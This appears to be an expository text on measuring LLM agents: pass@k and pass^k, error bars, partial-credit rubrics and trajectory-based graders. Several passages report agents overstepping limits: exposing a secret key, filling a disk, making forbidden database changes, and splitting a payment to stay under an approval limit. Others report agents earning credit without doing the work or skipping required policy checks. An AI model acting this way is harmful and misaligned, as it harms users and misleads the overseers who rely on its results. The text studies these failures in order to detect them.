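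Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. Their best agent, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Repeated runs of a task use the same customer instructions and data, and only the conversation varies. Pass^8 therefore measures how reliably an agent repeats the same task, not its chance of serving eight different customers correctly. If the customers' requests are independent draws from the same mix of tasks, that chance is pass@1 raised to the eighth power, or about 2% for this agent.

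An agent can improve on one measure but not another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Training clearly raised pass@1, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant. Pass^k appeared to improve more. The training seems mainly to have made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Users would notice the improvement if they ran the agent once per task, but would see little change if they already retried each task 20 times.

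Evaluators can also tune an agent for one measure at the expense of another. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts make it more likely that at least one will succeed.

### Test cases are not attempts

Both formulas need independent attempts at the whole task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which evaluators set *N* to the number of test cases for a single attempt and *C* to the number that passed. Suppose two agents each make one attempt and fail the task, but pass 40% of their tests. The agent that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, while the agent that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, because any group of five tests must include a success.

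This calculation counts each passed test as a success, even if the agent did not solve the task. Tests of the same patch are also not independent, since one bug can make many of them fail. In a simulation with eight attempts per task, the mistaken method gave three agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct method gave 0.00 to 0.12. The agents were artificial and the faulty code was in the researchers' own evaluation framework, so the simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is. Jiang and colleagues call the corrected measure "reliability@k", although it measures the chance of at least one success, not consistent success.

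### Two sources of uncertainty

A success rate would change if the evaluators repeated the runs, and it would also change if they had picked different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate these effects. Let *ρᵢ* be the agent's true chance of success on task *i*, *pᵢ* its observed pass rate on that task, and μ the average chance over all the tasks that the benchmark is meant to represent. Then

*pᵢ* − μ = (*ρᵢ* − μ) + (*pᵢ* − *ρᵢ*).

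The first bracket is how much easier or harder the task is than average, and the second is luck. Luck averages out to zero on every task, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of the first part across tasks is the between-task variance. The second part is the within-task variance: a single pass-or-fail run has a variance of *ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*), and averaging *N* runs divides it by *N*. Averaging over *M* independently chosen tasks divides the total by *M*:

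variance of the success rate = (between-task variance + within-task variance) / *M*

where the within-task variance is the average of *ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*) / *N*. More runs per task reduce only this part. More tasks reduce both.

With one run per task, the two parts always add up to μ(1 − μ), however much difficulty varies between tasks. The standard error for n tasks is therefore √(μ(1 − μ) / n). For 500 tasks and a success rate of 60%, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 56% to 64%.

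Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of a benchmark score if the agent's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance of a single run is 1/6. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. On 500 tasks, the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points with one run per task to 1.6 with four, and never goes below 1.3.

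That limit applies to claims about similar tasks outside the benchmark, such as other software issues. For a claim about these 500 tasks only, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so the between-task part of the standard error drops out and enough runs can make the rest as small as needed. A published error bar is hard to interpret unless the publisher specifies which kind of claim it applies to.

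Evaluators sometimes treat every run as a separate task. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure for the wider population of tasks was 7.3. The correct method gave the same success rate, so the mistake can't be detected from the score.

Even the correct formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller found that in reading tests with several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error up to three times as large. The usual error bars on the original SWE-bench may also be too narrow, because all its issues come from 12 projects. An agent that struggles with one project's code may fail many of that project's issues.

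### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of these 12 configurations through SWE-bench Verified ten times, attempting every task once per round, which produced 60,000 trajectories. A configuration's best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between rounds was typically about 1.5 points. Since most published scores come from a single round, a reported gain of two or three points could easily be luck.

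Scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of one) and should in theory produce the same output each time. In ten rounds at this setting, one agent built on the Qwen3-32B model scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Rounding errors in the hardware and the way servers batch requests can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run went on to search a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

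Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between rounds for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, but it did change the performance being measured. With one of the scaffolds, the DeepSWE-preview model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, even if it works. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time might then answer it correctly every time, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time might never do so. The variance within each question would become variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

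The DeepSWE-preview agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. If a single round is used to estimate its success rate on similar tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points. About half of the variance in this estimate comes from luck between rounds and half from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten rounds reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points for this particular benchmark, but only to about 1.6 for similar tasks, because extra rounds don't reduce the variance from the choice of tasks.

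Results can vary even more between runs when tasks are longer and less familiar. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration five times and found that 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, more than half of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

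Much of the uncertainty about tasks cancels out when two agents attempt the same ones. A benchmark with unusually hard tasks lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two agents' scores on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences:

standard error of the gap = √(variance of the task differences / *M*)

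Suppose agents A and B each attempt 500 tasks once, and A scores 60% and B 57%. Both pass 245 tasks, A alone passes another 55, and B alone passes another 40. A's result minus B's is 1 on 55 tasks, −1 on 40 and 0 on the rest, so the variance of the difference is 95/500 − 0.03², or about 0.189. The standard error of the gap is therefore √(0.189/500), or about 1.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 3.1 points.

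Even the paired interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, so B could still be the better agent. More runs can help a lot, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks but none of the random variation between runs of the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across a large set of language-model tests, that this random variation usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions. If it accounts for two-thirds of the variance in this example, five runs per task would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. A three-point gap would then have an interval from 0.4 to 5.6, which excludes zero.

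Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of two versions of the Qwen model shows the benefit of pairing on real tasks. On 98 retail tasks, the versions had success rates of 64.0% and 67.9%, each with a standard error of more than four points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 5.9 points for the difference, which is larger than the difference. Pairing the scores by task reduces it to 0.8 points. The paired data also show that the new version did better on 45 tasks but worse on 16, which can't be seen from the averages.

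### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of σ points between rounds, and the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

15.7 × σ² / *d*²

rounds. For the typical σ of 1.5, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point gap takes 9 rounds and a one-point gap takes 36. A five-point gap takes only 2. Halving the gap quadruples the cost, so it is worth measuring σ in a small trial first. With the lowest σ they observed, 0.7 points, a one-point gap takes 8 rounds instead of 36.

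These figures apply to comparing agents on this benchmark's tasks. For a claim about tasks in general, Miller advises adding runs until the within-task variance is much smaller than the between-task variance. After that, more runs barely reduce the total variance, so if the result is still too uncertain, the evaluators need more tasks.

Repeating runs does not remove differences between test set-ups. If one developer allows agents more memory than another, its agents will have that advantage in every run. Anthropic therefore advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It also suggests spreading runs over several days, because its staff have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the model's responses.

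## Partial credit

Under a success rate, an agent that fills in a long expense claim correctly but never submits it scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. On hard benchmarks, every agent can score zero, so the scores can't distinguish between them. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, gave agents "capture the flag" challenges, in which they must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. In preliminary tests, no agent reached the final flag in any of the ten main challenges, so every success rate would have been zero. In the main experiment, the researchers instead counted intermediate milestones, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. By that count, the ten models averaged between 5% and 35%.

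Partial credit gives a run a score between 0 and 1 according to how much of the task the agent completed. Designers usually divide the task into checkpoints, which are conditions that earn points when met, or write a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry different weights. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes three runs of a data-analysis task that all failed the official tests but met three, five and nine of the nine requirements on the researchers' checklist.

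### Adding up progress

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a measure called the progress rate, which later work has extended. They split a task into *K* subgoals and check after every step which ones the agent has met. The progress rate after step *t* is

*rₜ* = the highest value, over all steps up to *t*, of (subgoals met) / *K*.

To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take out an egg, wash it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. Some tasks have no natural subgoals, so Ma and colleagues compare the current state directly with the goal. In a spreadsheet task, filling in one more cell raised the rate from 0.47 to 0.49. Because the formula takes the highest value so far, an agent that completes most of a spreadsheet and then deletes a column keeps the credit.

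*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) scores only the final state. It has 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. After the run, the grader checks files, settings and websites against all the checkpoints, and the agent can meet them in any order. Code does most of the checking. A language model checks things such as whether an edited image looks right, and its checks account for 11.53% of the total score.

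Longer tasks may need a hierarchy. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them against rubrics with 8,316 individual requirements. Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, below it are the paper's main contributions, and at the ends of the branches are requirements that a grader can pass or fail. Every other node gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

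score of a node = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where *s* is the score of each lower node and *w* its weight. A requirement's share of the final score is the product of its shares at each level. If a contribution carries a quarter of the total weight, one of its experiments carries half of that, and a requirement carries a fifth of the experiment, the requirement is worth 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 2.5% of the score.

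Some of these requirements check whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Checking the results would be enough to test replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

A partial score can also reward speed. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, plot an agent's progress after each turn of a conversation and measure the area under the curve. Suppose two agents finish a task in four turns. After the first turn, one has met three-quarters of the subgoals and the other a quarter, and neither makes further progress until the last turn. Their areas are 2.75 and 1.25. Chong and colleagues recommend this measure when early progress makes the rest easier, as in finding the right room in a building. When order doesn't matter, as in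 booking a flight and a hotel, they divide final progress by the number of turns, which gives both agents 0.25. They also report the best progress in *k* runs, averaged over tasks. Like pass@k, this assumes that the user can tell which attempt was best.

### Rules that favour finished work

A simple average gives the last checkpoint no more importance than its points, even if the rest of the work is useless without it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, therefore reserve half the score for finishing. Their benchmark has 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, and each task's score is

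0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0).

An agent that earns 90% of the points gets 0.45, and one that earns them all gets 1.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-research tasks, distinguishes between critical and non-critical criteria. Its rubrics are also trees, but they combine scores by a rule called "gate-then-average":

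- If any critical item below a node scores less than 1, the node scores 0.
- If all the critical items score 1, the node's score is the average of its non-critical items.
- If all the critical items score 1 and there are no others, the node scores 1.

In one task, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Only the budget is critical, so the agent scores 0 if the total exceeds it. If the total is within the budget and four of the five pieces meet their requirements, the agent scores 0.8.

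Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, adapted this design for 120 PowerPoint tasks and found the rule too harsh. In their example, an agent had to add a fourth processor to a diagram. It drew the new circle, but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related chart. The rule in *Mind2Web 2* would give this 0. Gandhi and colleagues instead use

score = max(0, *C* − 0.3 × (1 − *N*))

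where *C* is the average score on critical items and *N* the average on non-critical ones. If all the items are of the same kind, the score is their average. Failures on minor items can cost at most 0.3, and success on them earns nothing by itself. This matters because some minor items, such as leaving the other slides unchanged, are ones that an agent can meet by doing nothing.

The differences between these rules are large. Take a task with three critical items and two minor ones, all worth the same number of points, and two runs that each miss one item:

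| Rule | Run that misses a critical item | Run that misses a minor item |
|---|---:|---:|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| PPT-Eval | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on the task. A shopper with a fixed budget can't use a list that exceeds it, but someone editing slides can move a misplaced circle in seconds.

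### How a formula can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent A finishes two of four tasks and earns no points on the others. Agent B earns 80% of the points on all four and finishes none.

| Agent | Points earned on each task | Success rate | Simple average | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

B leads by a wide margin on the simple average, but A leads on TheAgentCompany's formula. This reversal is due entirely to the choice of formula.

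The size of the completion bonus decides whether A or B ranks first. If the bonus makes up a share *w* of the score, A gets 0.5 whatever *w* is, because it earns either everything or nothing on each task. B gets 0.8 × (1 − *w*), so A ranks first when *w* is above 0.375. TheAgentCompany sets *w* at 0.5, which puts A first, but a *w* of 0.3 would put B first with 0.56. Xu and colleagues chose the bonus to encourage full completion, and no experiment could show that 0.5 is the correct value.

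TheAgentCompany's score, averaged over tasks, is halfway between the success rate and the average share of points earned, so readers can calculate that share from the other two figures. The best agent in the paper, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a success rate of 30.3% and a score of 39.3%. Its average share of points was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. The tasks it finished account for 30.3 percentage points of that, which means it earned an average of about 26% of the points on the tasks it did not finish.

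### Designing the checkpoints

A benchmark's designer has to decide how much each checkpoint is worth. Starace and colleagues set weights by importance, not difficulty, and wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors. Xu and colleagues had a person who had not written the task check that its points reflected the importance of each part. Equal weights still depend on the designer's choices, because a requirement split into four items counts four times as much as one left whole. Arranging the items in a tree limits this effect, because splitting a requirement doesn't change the share of the score given to the branch above it. Evaluators can also recalculate a ranking with other reasonable weights to check whether the order depends partly on the designer's preferences.

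Easy early checkpoints can make weak agents look more capable than they are. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps, mainly by surveying the target, and then tended to get lost. A rubric with many checkpoints for that stage would give these agents a respectable score. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore has annotators check that each checkpoint marks meaningful progress. Benchmark designers can also test a rubric by scoring an agent that does no real work, like the trivial agents that exposed faults in τ-bench. Qin and colleagues scored four such runs with their checklists, and all four got 0.

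Giving points for work that merely looks right causes a similar problem. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of their benchmark that grades only whether the code appears correct, without running it. For agents built on OpenAI's o1 model, this score had a correlation of 0.48 with the full one, so it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. An agent may also find a way to earn points without doing the work. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grading code checks only the places along it, a driving route could pass. *OSWorld 2.0* describes looking for such loopholes by reading trajectories and having coding agents write adversarial tests.

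One mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, choosing the wrong paper makes both answers wrong. *Mind2Web 2* marks such items as sequential, so if an agent fails one, the items that depend on it aren't evaluated. This prevents the agent from earning credit for the correct email address of the wrong author, but it still loses the points for both items. The tree can limit the loss. If a task asks for five papers and the email address for each, and each paper has its own branch, the agent loses at most a fifth of the score for one wrong paper. Qin and colleagues also require that no two items on a checklist test the same thing.

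Checkpoints can also be written as if there were only one way to do the task. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took theirs from solutions that people had published online, and a published solution may describe only one of several routes. They recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each route, although they found no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand. Ma and colleagues instead edited about 5% of their problems so that each had only one possible sequence of subgoals. That makes scoring simpler, but it removes some of the freedom that makes agents hard to grade. Scoring only the final state avoids the problem, but gives no credit for useful discoveries that the agent never wrote down. *OSWorld 2.0* runs several agents on each task before release to find solutions that the designers did not expect.

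A rubric may contain requirements that the task never stated, a fault OpenAI also found in SWE-bench Verified's tests. Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent, which has to work out from a paper what to replicate. To make this fair, they give the agent clarifications from the paper's authors, including which parts are out of scope. Qin and colleagues have a language model write the checklist and require every item to quote the task's instructions word for word. Software then checks that each quotation is genuine, and all 713 items for 87 tasks passed this and the other automatic checks. A genuine quotation shows that an item has a basis in the task, but the checklist may still omit something that matters.

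Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, extended TheAgentCompany with 12 finance tasks, each with a vaguer and a more detailed version of the instructions. Agents generally passed more checkpoints with the detailed version, which specified file locations and formats. Some of the points lost on the vaguer version may therefore reflect wrong guesses about what the grader would check, although detailed instructions also make the task easier. The study was small and mainly used one agent.

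### When the record does not show the answer

A grader that works from a trajectory can't always tell whether the agent met a requirement. The log may show that the agent saved a file, but not what the file contained. Qin and colleagues let their LLM judge answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" for each item, and leave abstentions out of the calculation:

score = yes / (yes + no)

A run with four yeses, two noes and two abstentions scores 4/6, or 0.67. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 0.50. However, a run with one yes and seven abstentions scores a perfect 1. Qin and colleagues therefore also report evidence coverage, the share of items that the judge could decide, which is 75% for the first run and 12.5% for the second.

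Treating abstentions as failures would have widened the average gap between passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445. Qin and colleagues rejected this option because the improvement came from counting missing evidence as evidence of failure.

Their checklist can also include the benchmark's official verdict as one more item. In one of the three data-analysis runs, the log contained evidence that the run met all nine requirements, but the official tests rejected the saved file. The run scores 9/9 on the log alone and 9/10 with the official verdict included. Including the verdict keeps a failed run from getting a perfect score, but it also lets any errors in the official tests affect the score.

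The official verdict is often needed to tell a passing run from a failing one. Human annotators who saw only the logs gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress and failing runs 7.88. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. Qin and colleagues had both a passing and a failing run to compare for 74 of that benchmark's problems, and in 58 of these pairs both runs got the same score from the log.

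### What an unfinished task is worth

The main objection to partial credit is that a task that is 90% complete may be worth nothing to the user. An expense claim with one wrong amount may be rejected, just like an empty one. A partly completed task can also leave the user worse off than before. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key in the process, and another filled an almost full disk with audio files for a mixing task. In TheAgentCompany, an agent that could not find the right colleague to ask gave another user that colleague's name.

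None of the formulas above can produce a negative score. An agent that does damage after earning a few points therefore scores higher than one that does nothing, unless the rubric makes avoiding the damage a critical item. *OSWorld 2.0* reports harmful side effects separately for a subset of its tasks.

Defenders of partial credit can argue that it measures how far an agent got, not how useful the result was. Unfinished work is also sometimes useful if a person can complete it quickly, like the patches that METR judged quicker to repair than to write from scratch. But a partial score doesn't measure repair time. An agent that scores 90% may have lost the other 10% to a spelling mistake or to the hardest part of the task.

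It is sensible to publish both the partial score and the success rate, as most of these benchmarks do. *OSWorld 2.0* treats full completion as its main result. Qin and colleagues add a separate measure of whether the agent violated any item, because a high average can hide a single fatal mistake.

An agent can look much closer to human performance on partial score than on success rate. On *Mind2Web 2*, OpenAI's Deep Research agent had a partial score of 0.54 and a success rate of 28%, while people had 0.79 and 54% on a subset of the tasks. The agent therefore reached 68% of the human partial score and 52% of the human success rate.

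### Do partial scores rank agents better?

Partial scores should distinguish between weak agents better than success rates do, and the reverse should hold for strong agents. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, and an agent passes each one independently with probability *p*. Its expected partial score is *p*, but its chance of finishing the task is *p*²⁷. Raising *p* from 0.30 to 0.50 adds 20 percentage points to the partial score but leaves the success rate near zero. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.98 adds only 3 points to the partial score but raises the success rate from 25% to 58%.

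Real checkpoints are not independent. If they were, agents that earn about half the points on *OSWorld 2.0* would finish almost no tasks, but the best ones finish 13% to 21%. Published results still fit the general pattern. Ma and colleagues argue that progress rate separates models better than success rate does, and their clearest example involves two weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, but progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. Among stronger agents on *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 5.3 points on partial credit (54.8% to 49.5%) and by a wider 7.6 points on completion (20.6% to 13.0%).

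Agents usually rank in the same order on partial credit as on success rate. In TheAgentCompany, all eight configurations with commercial models rank the same on both measures, which is not surprising because the success rate makes up half of the partial-credit score. The seven computer-use models in *PPT-Eval* also keep their overall order. Where agents change places, the differences are often small. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but behind on completion (13.0% to 18.2%). With 108 tasks, the standard error of the completion gap is about five points if the two results are independent, so chance could explain both differences.

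In *AgentBoard*, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% to 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% to 10.0%). Its success rate was lower because it often did the work in tool-use tasks and then failed to issue the "finish" command. Ma and colleagues count this in favour of the progress rate, which is less sensitive to such quirks. That is reasonable for a researcher studying what the model can do, but a user waiting for the agent to hand over its work would prefer the success rate.

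Partial scores can also hide differences in success rates. ChatGPT Search, OpenAI's Operator and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research all scored 0.26 on *Mind2Web 2*, but their success rates were 6%, 10% and 11%. Across all ten systems, partial scores covered a slightly wider range than success rates (28 points compared with 22), and both varied by about 1 to 4 points between runs. Partial credit therefore separated the systems only slightly better on this benchmark. *Mind2Web 2* suggests its 130 tasks are enough because each contains dozens or hundreds of items. But items from the same task tend to pass or fail together, so they are no substitute for more tasks.

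How well partial scores match human judgements of progress depends on the tasks. Four of the *AgentBoard* researchers rated 60 trajectories for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate for every kind. Qin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between their checklist scores and human ratings of 96 runs. Their annotators often disagreed with one another about overall progress, and the tasks had no agreed list of subgoals. When annotators preferred one run to another, the checklist scores matched their preference 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a judge that gave each run a single overall score.

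Gandhi and colleagues tested their PowerPoint rubrics on attempts that people had deliberately completed to different degrees. The rubrics put the attempts in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. All the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones got the expected score. But only 44% of the attempts with "some progress" scored between 0 and 0.5 as intended, and only 62% of those with "significant progress" scored between 0.5 and 1. A higher score usually means a better attempt, but a score of 0.4 doesn't reliably mean that the agent did less than half the work.

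Partial scores can also reveal differences between failed runs. Qin and colleagues compared 1,946 pairs of runs by agents that were identical except that one had a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of work. In 879 pairs, both runs failed. The run with the skill scored more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. A success rate would show no change in any of the 879. But random variation between runs would also produce about as many gains as losses, so the researchers would need repeated runs of each agent with and without the skill to show that it caused the changes.

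## Scoring the steps as well as the result

Success rates and partial credit both measure how much of a task an agent completed. But an agent can complete a task in a way its operator would not allow, or fail despite doing everything right. Some graders therefore score the trajectory, meaning the steps the agent took, including which tools it called, whether it broke any rules, and how much time or money it spent. Code can do much of this scoring without an LLM judge.

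### When process and outcome differ

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give each run of a web-browsing agent two scores. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. The process score is

process score = points earned / points available

counting only the rubric items that apply. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of those two items counts.

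The process and outcome scores should differ when something outside the agent's control decides the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because it has no password for the site gets full marks for process and 0 for outcome. Rosset and colleagues also excuse agents when a product is sold out or a business has closed, but not when the agent picks the wrong product or gives up after one attempt. In the login example, the user still has no product, so only the outcome score matters to them. A developer also needs the process score to see that a better product search would not have helped.

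An agent that gets the right result by breaking a rule should also score differently from one that follows the rules. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) describes a simulated support desk where agents must confirm that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If an agent skips this check and the customer happens to be eligible for a full refund, the customer receives the same money, and can receive the same message, as if the agent had checked.

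| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | Checks eligibility, then refunds the customer | Finds the right product, but a login wall blocks the purchase |
| Faulty steps | Refunds an eligible customer without checking | Buys the wrong product |

### Comparing a run with a reference

One way to score the steps is to write down the tool calls in a correct solution and compare the agent's calls with them. There are several versions:

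- **Exact match** requires the same calls in the same order, and no others.
- **Same order** requires every reference call in the reference order, but allows extra calls.
- **Any order** requires every reference call, but allows extra calls and ignores the order.
- **Precision** is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that the agent made.

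Suppose a customer wants a later flight. The reference has four calls: look up the customer, look up the reservation, search for flights and change the flight.

| What the agent does | Exact match | Same order | Any order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Follows the reference | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Looks up the reservation before the customer | fail | fail | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
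| Also checks the new flight's status | fail | pass | pass | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Also cancels another reservation | fail | pass | pass | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Changes the flight without looking anything up | fail | fail | fail | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Swapping the two lookups makes no difference to the customer, but it fails exact match. The extra status check also fails exact match, although it is a more careful approach than the reference. That check gets the same scores as cancelling another reservation, because none of the five measures distinguishes a harmless lookup from a destructive change.

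A grader can avoid this by comparing only writes, the calls that change something. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts a τ²-bench run as faulty if it includes any write outside the reference set, regardless of order. This rule catches the extra cancellation and accepts both harmless variations, but it also accepts the agent that changed the flight without looking anything up.

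Scoring that ignores the order of steps can also miss a policy violation. In one airline task, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights. An agent requested the flight change first, but the policy forbids changing flights on a basic-economy ticket. The request was among the reference calls, so a comparison that ignored order would have accepted it.

### Rules and side effects

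A grader can check rules that every acceptable solution must follow, instead of comparing a run with one solution. Im tested a simple rule that compares whether a task calls for a database change with whether the agent made one. It flagged all 11 forbidden changes that human annotators had confirmed, including the airline cancellation. But it would miss an agent that changed the wrong flight, because the task called for a change and the agent made one.

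How often agents make forbidden changes depends partly on their tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that enforce the policy from tools that check only whether a request is valid. If a shop's cancellation tool requires the order to be pending, a request to cancel any other order produces an error and changes nothing. The airline tools in τ²-bench lack such checks, which may partly explain why uncalled-for changes were far more common in Im's airline runs without safeguards (19.3%) than in the matching retail runs (0.8%).

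Mohammadi used eight rules for things such as the refund amount and the order of certain steps. To test the rules, Mohammadi inserted a single fault into each of several correct runs, using six kinds of fault in all. The rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two. They missed agents that looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, because no rule required the policy lookup. They also missed invented promises to customers, because no rule covered the text of replies.

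Mohammadi then tried a stricter rule that required a fixed sequence of tools. It caught all 50 missing policy lookups, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the original rules. Like exact match, such a rule can reject valid alternatives.

Designers can check whether rules are too strict by applying them to correct solutions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* replayed the 49 writes in the airline reference solutions, and its rules blocked none. Designers can also generate rules automatically. AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience*, extracts them from an agent's instructions. Its developers tested it on 424 τ²-bench trajectories.

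Side effects are harder to check for because nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. Evaluators also usually can't inspect a live shopping site's records as they can a test database. Rosset and colleagues therefore have a language model search the trajectory for things the user did not request, such as a warranty added to a purchase. An unrequested purchase almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to how serious it is.

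*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) explains that checking each step separately can also miss violations that involve several steps. Suppose an agent may approve payments of up to $1,000, and it splits a $4,500 invoice into five payments of $900. Each payment passes the check, so the grader has to track the total to catch the violation. Other violations depend on facts that the agent never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending a document when the policy depends on who the recipient is. A grader will miss this too if it sees only the trajectory and can't consult the organisation's records.

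### Right results by the wrong route

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents reach the correct database state without making the checks the policy requires. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and mentions booking it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without checking the booking time. The customer is telling the truth, so the run passes.

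Their method has four steps:

1. An existing tool called ToolGuard uses language models to turn the written policy into code that checks each type of write.
2. For every write in a trajectory, the researchers run this code with the same inputs that the agent used.
3. When the code needs a piece of information, a search program looks for an earlier tool call that gave the agent the same information.
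4. If there is no such call and the final database state is correct, the run counts as a near-miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested agents built on six models, running each agent four times on each of the 50 tasks in a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline domain. Near-misses made up 4.0% to 8.5% of all runs and 8.4% to 17.3% of runs with at least one write. The second range is a share of runs, not of writes as Im reports. The paper's figures also imply that about 7% to 16% of passing runs were near-misses. In the most common near-miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight was available.

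These rates depend heavily on the search program in the third step. One researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. A program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels perfectly. A program written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every real near-miss but also raised many false alarms, which would have put the rate at 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. The researchers chose Claude's program because of this test, so its perfect result may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

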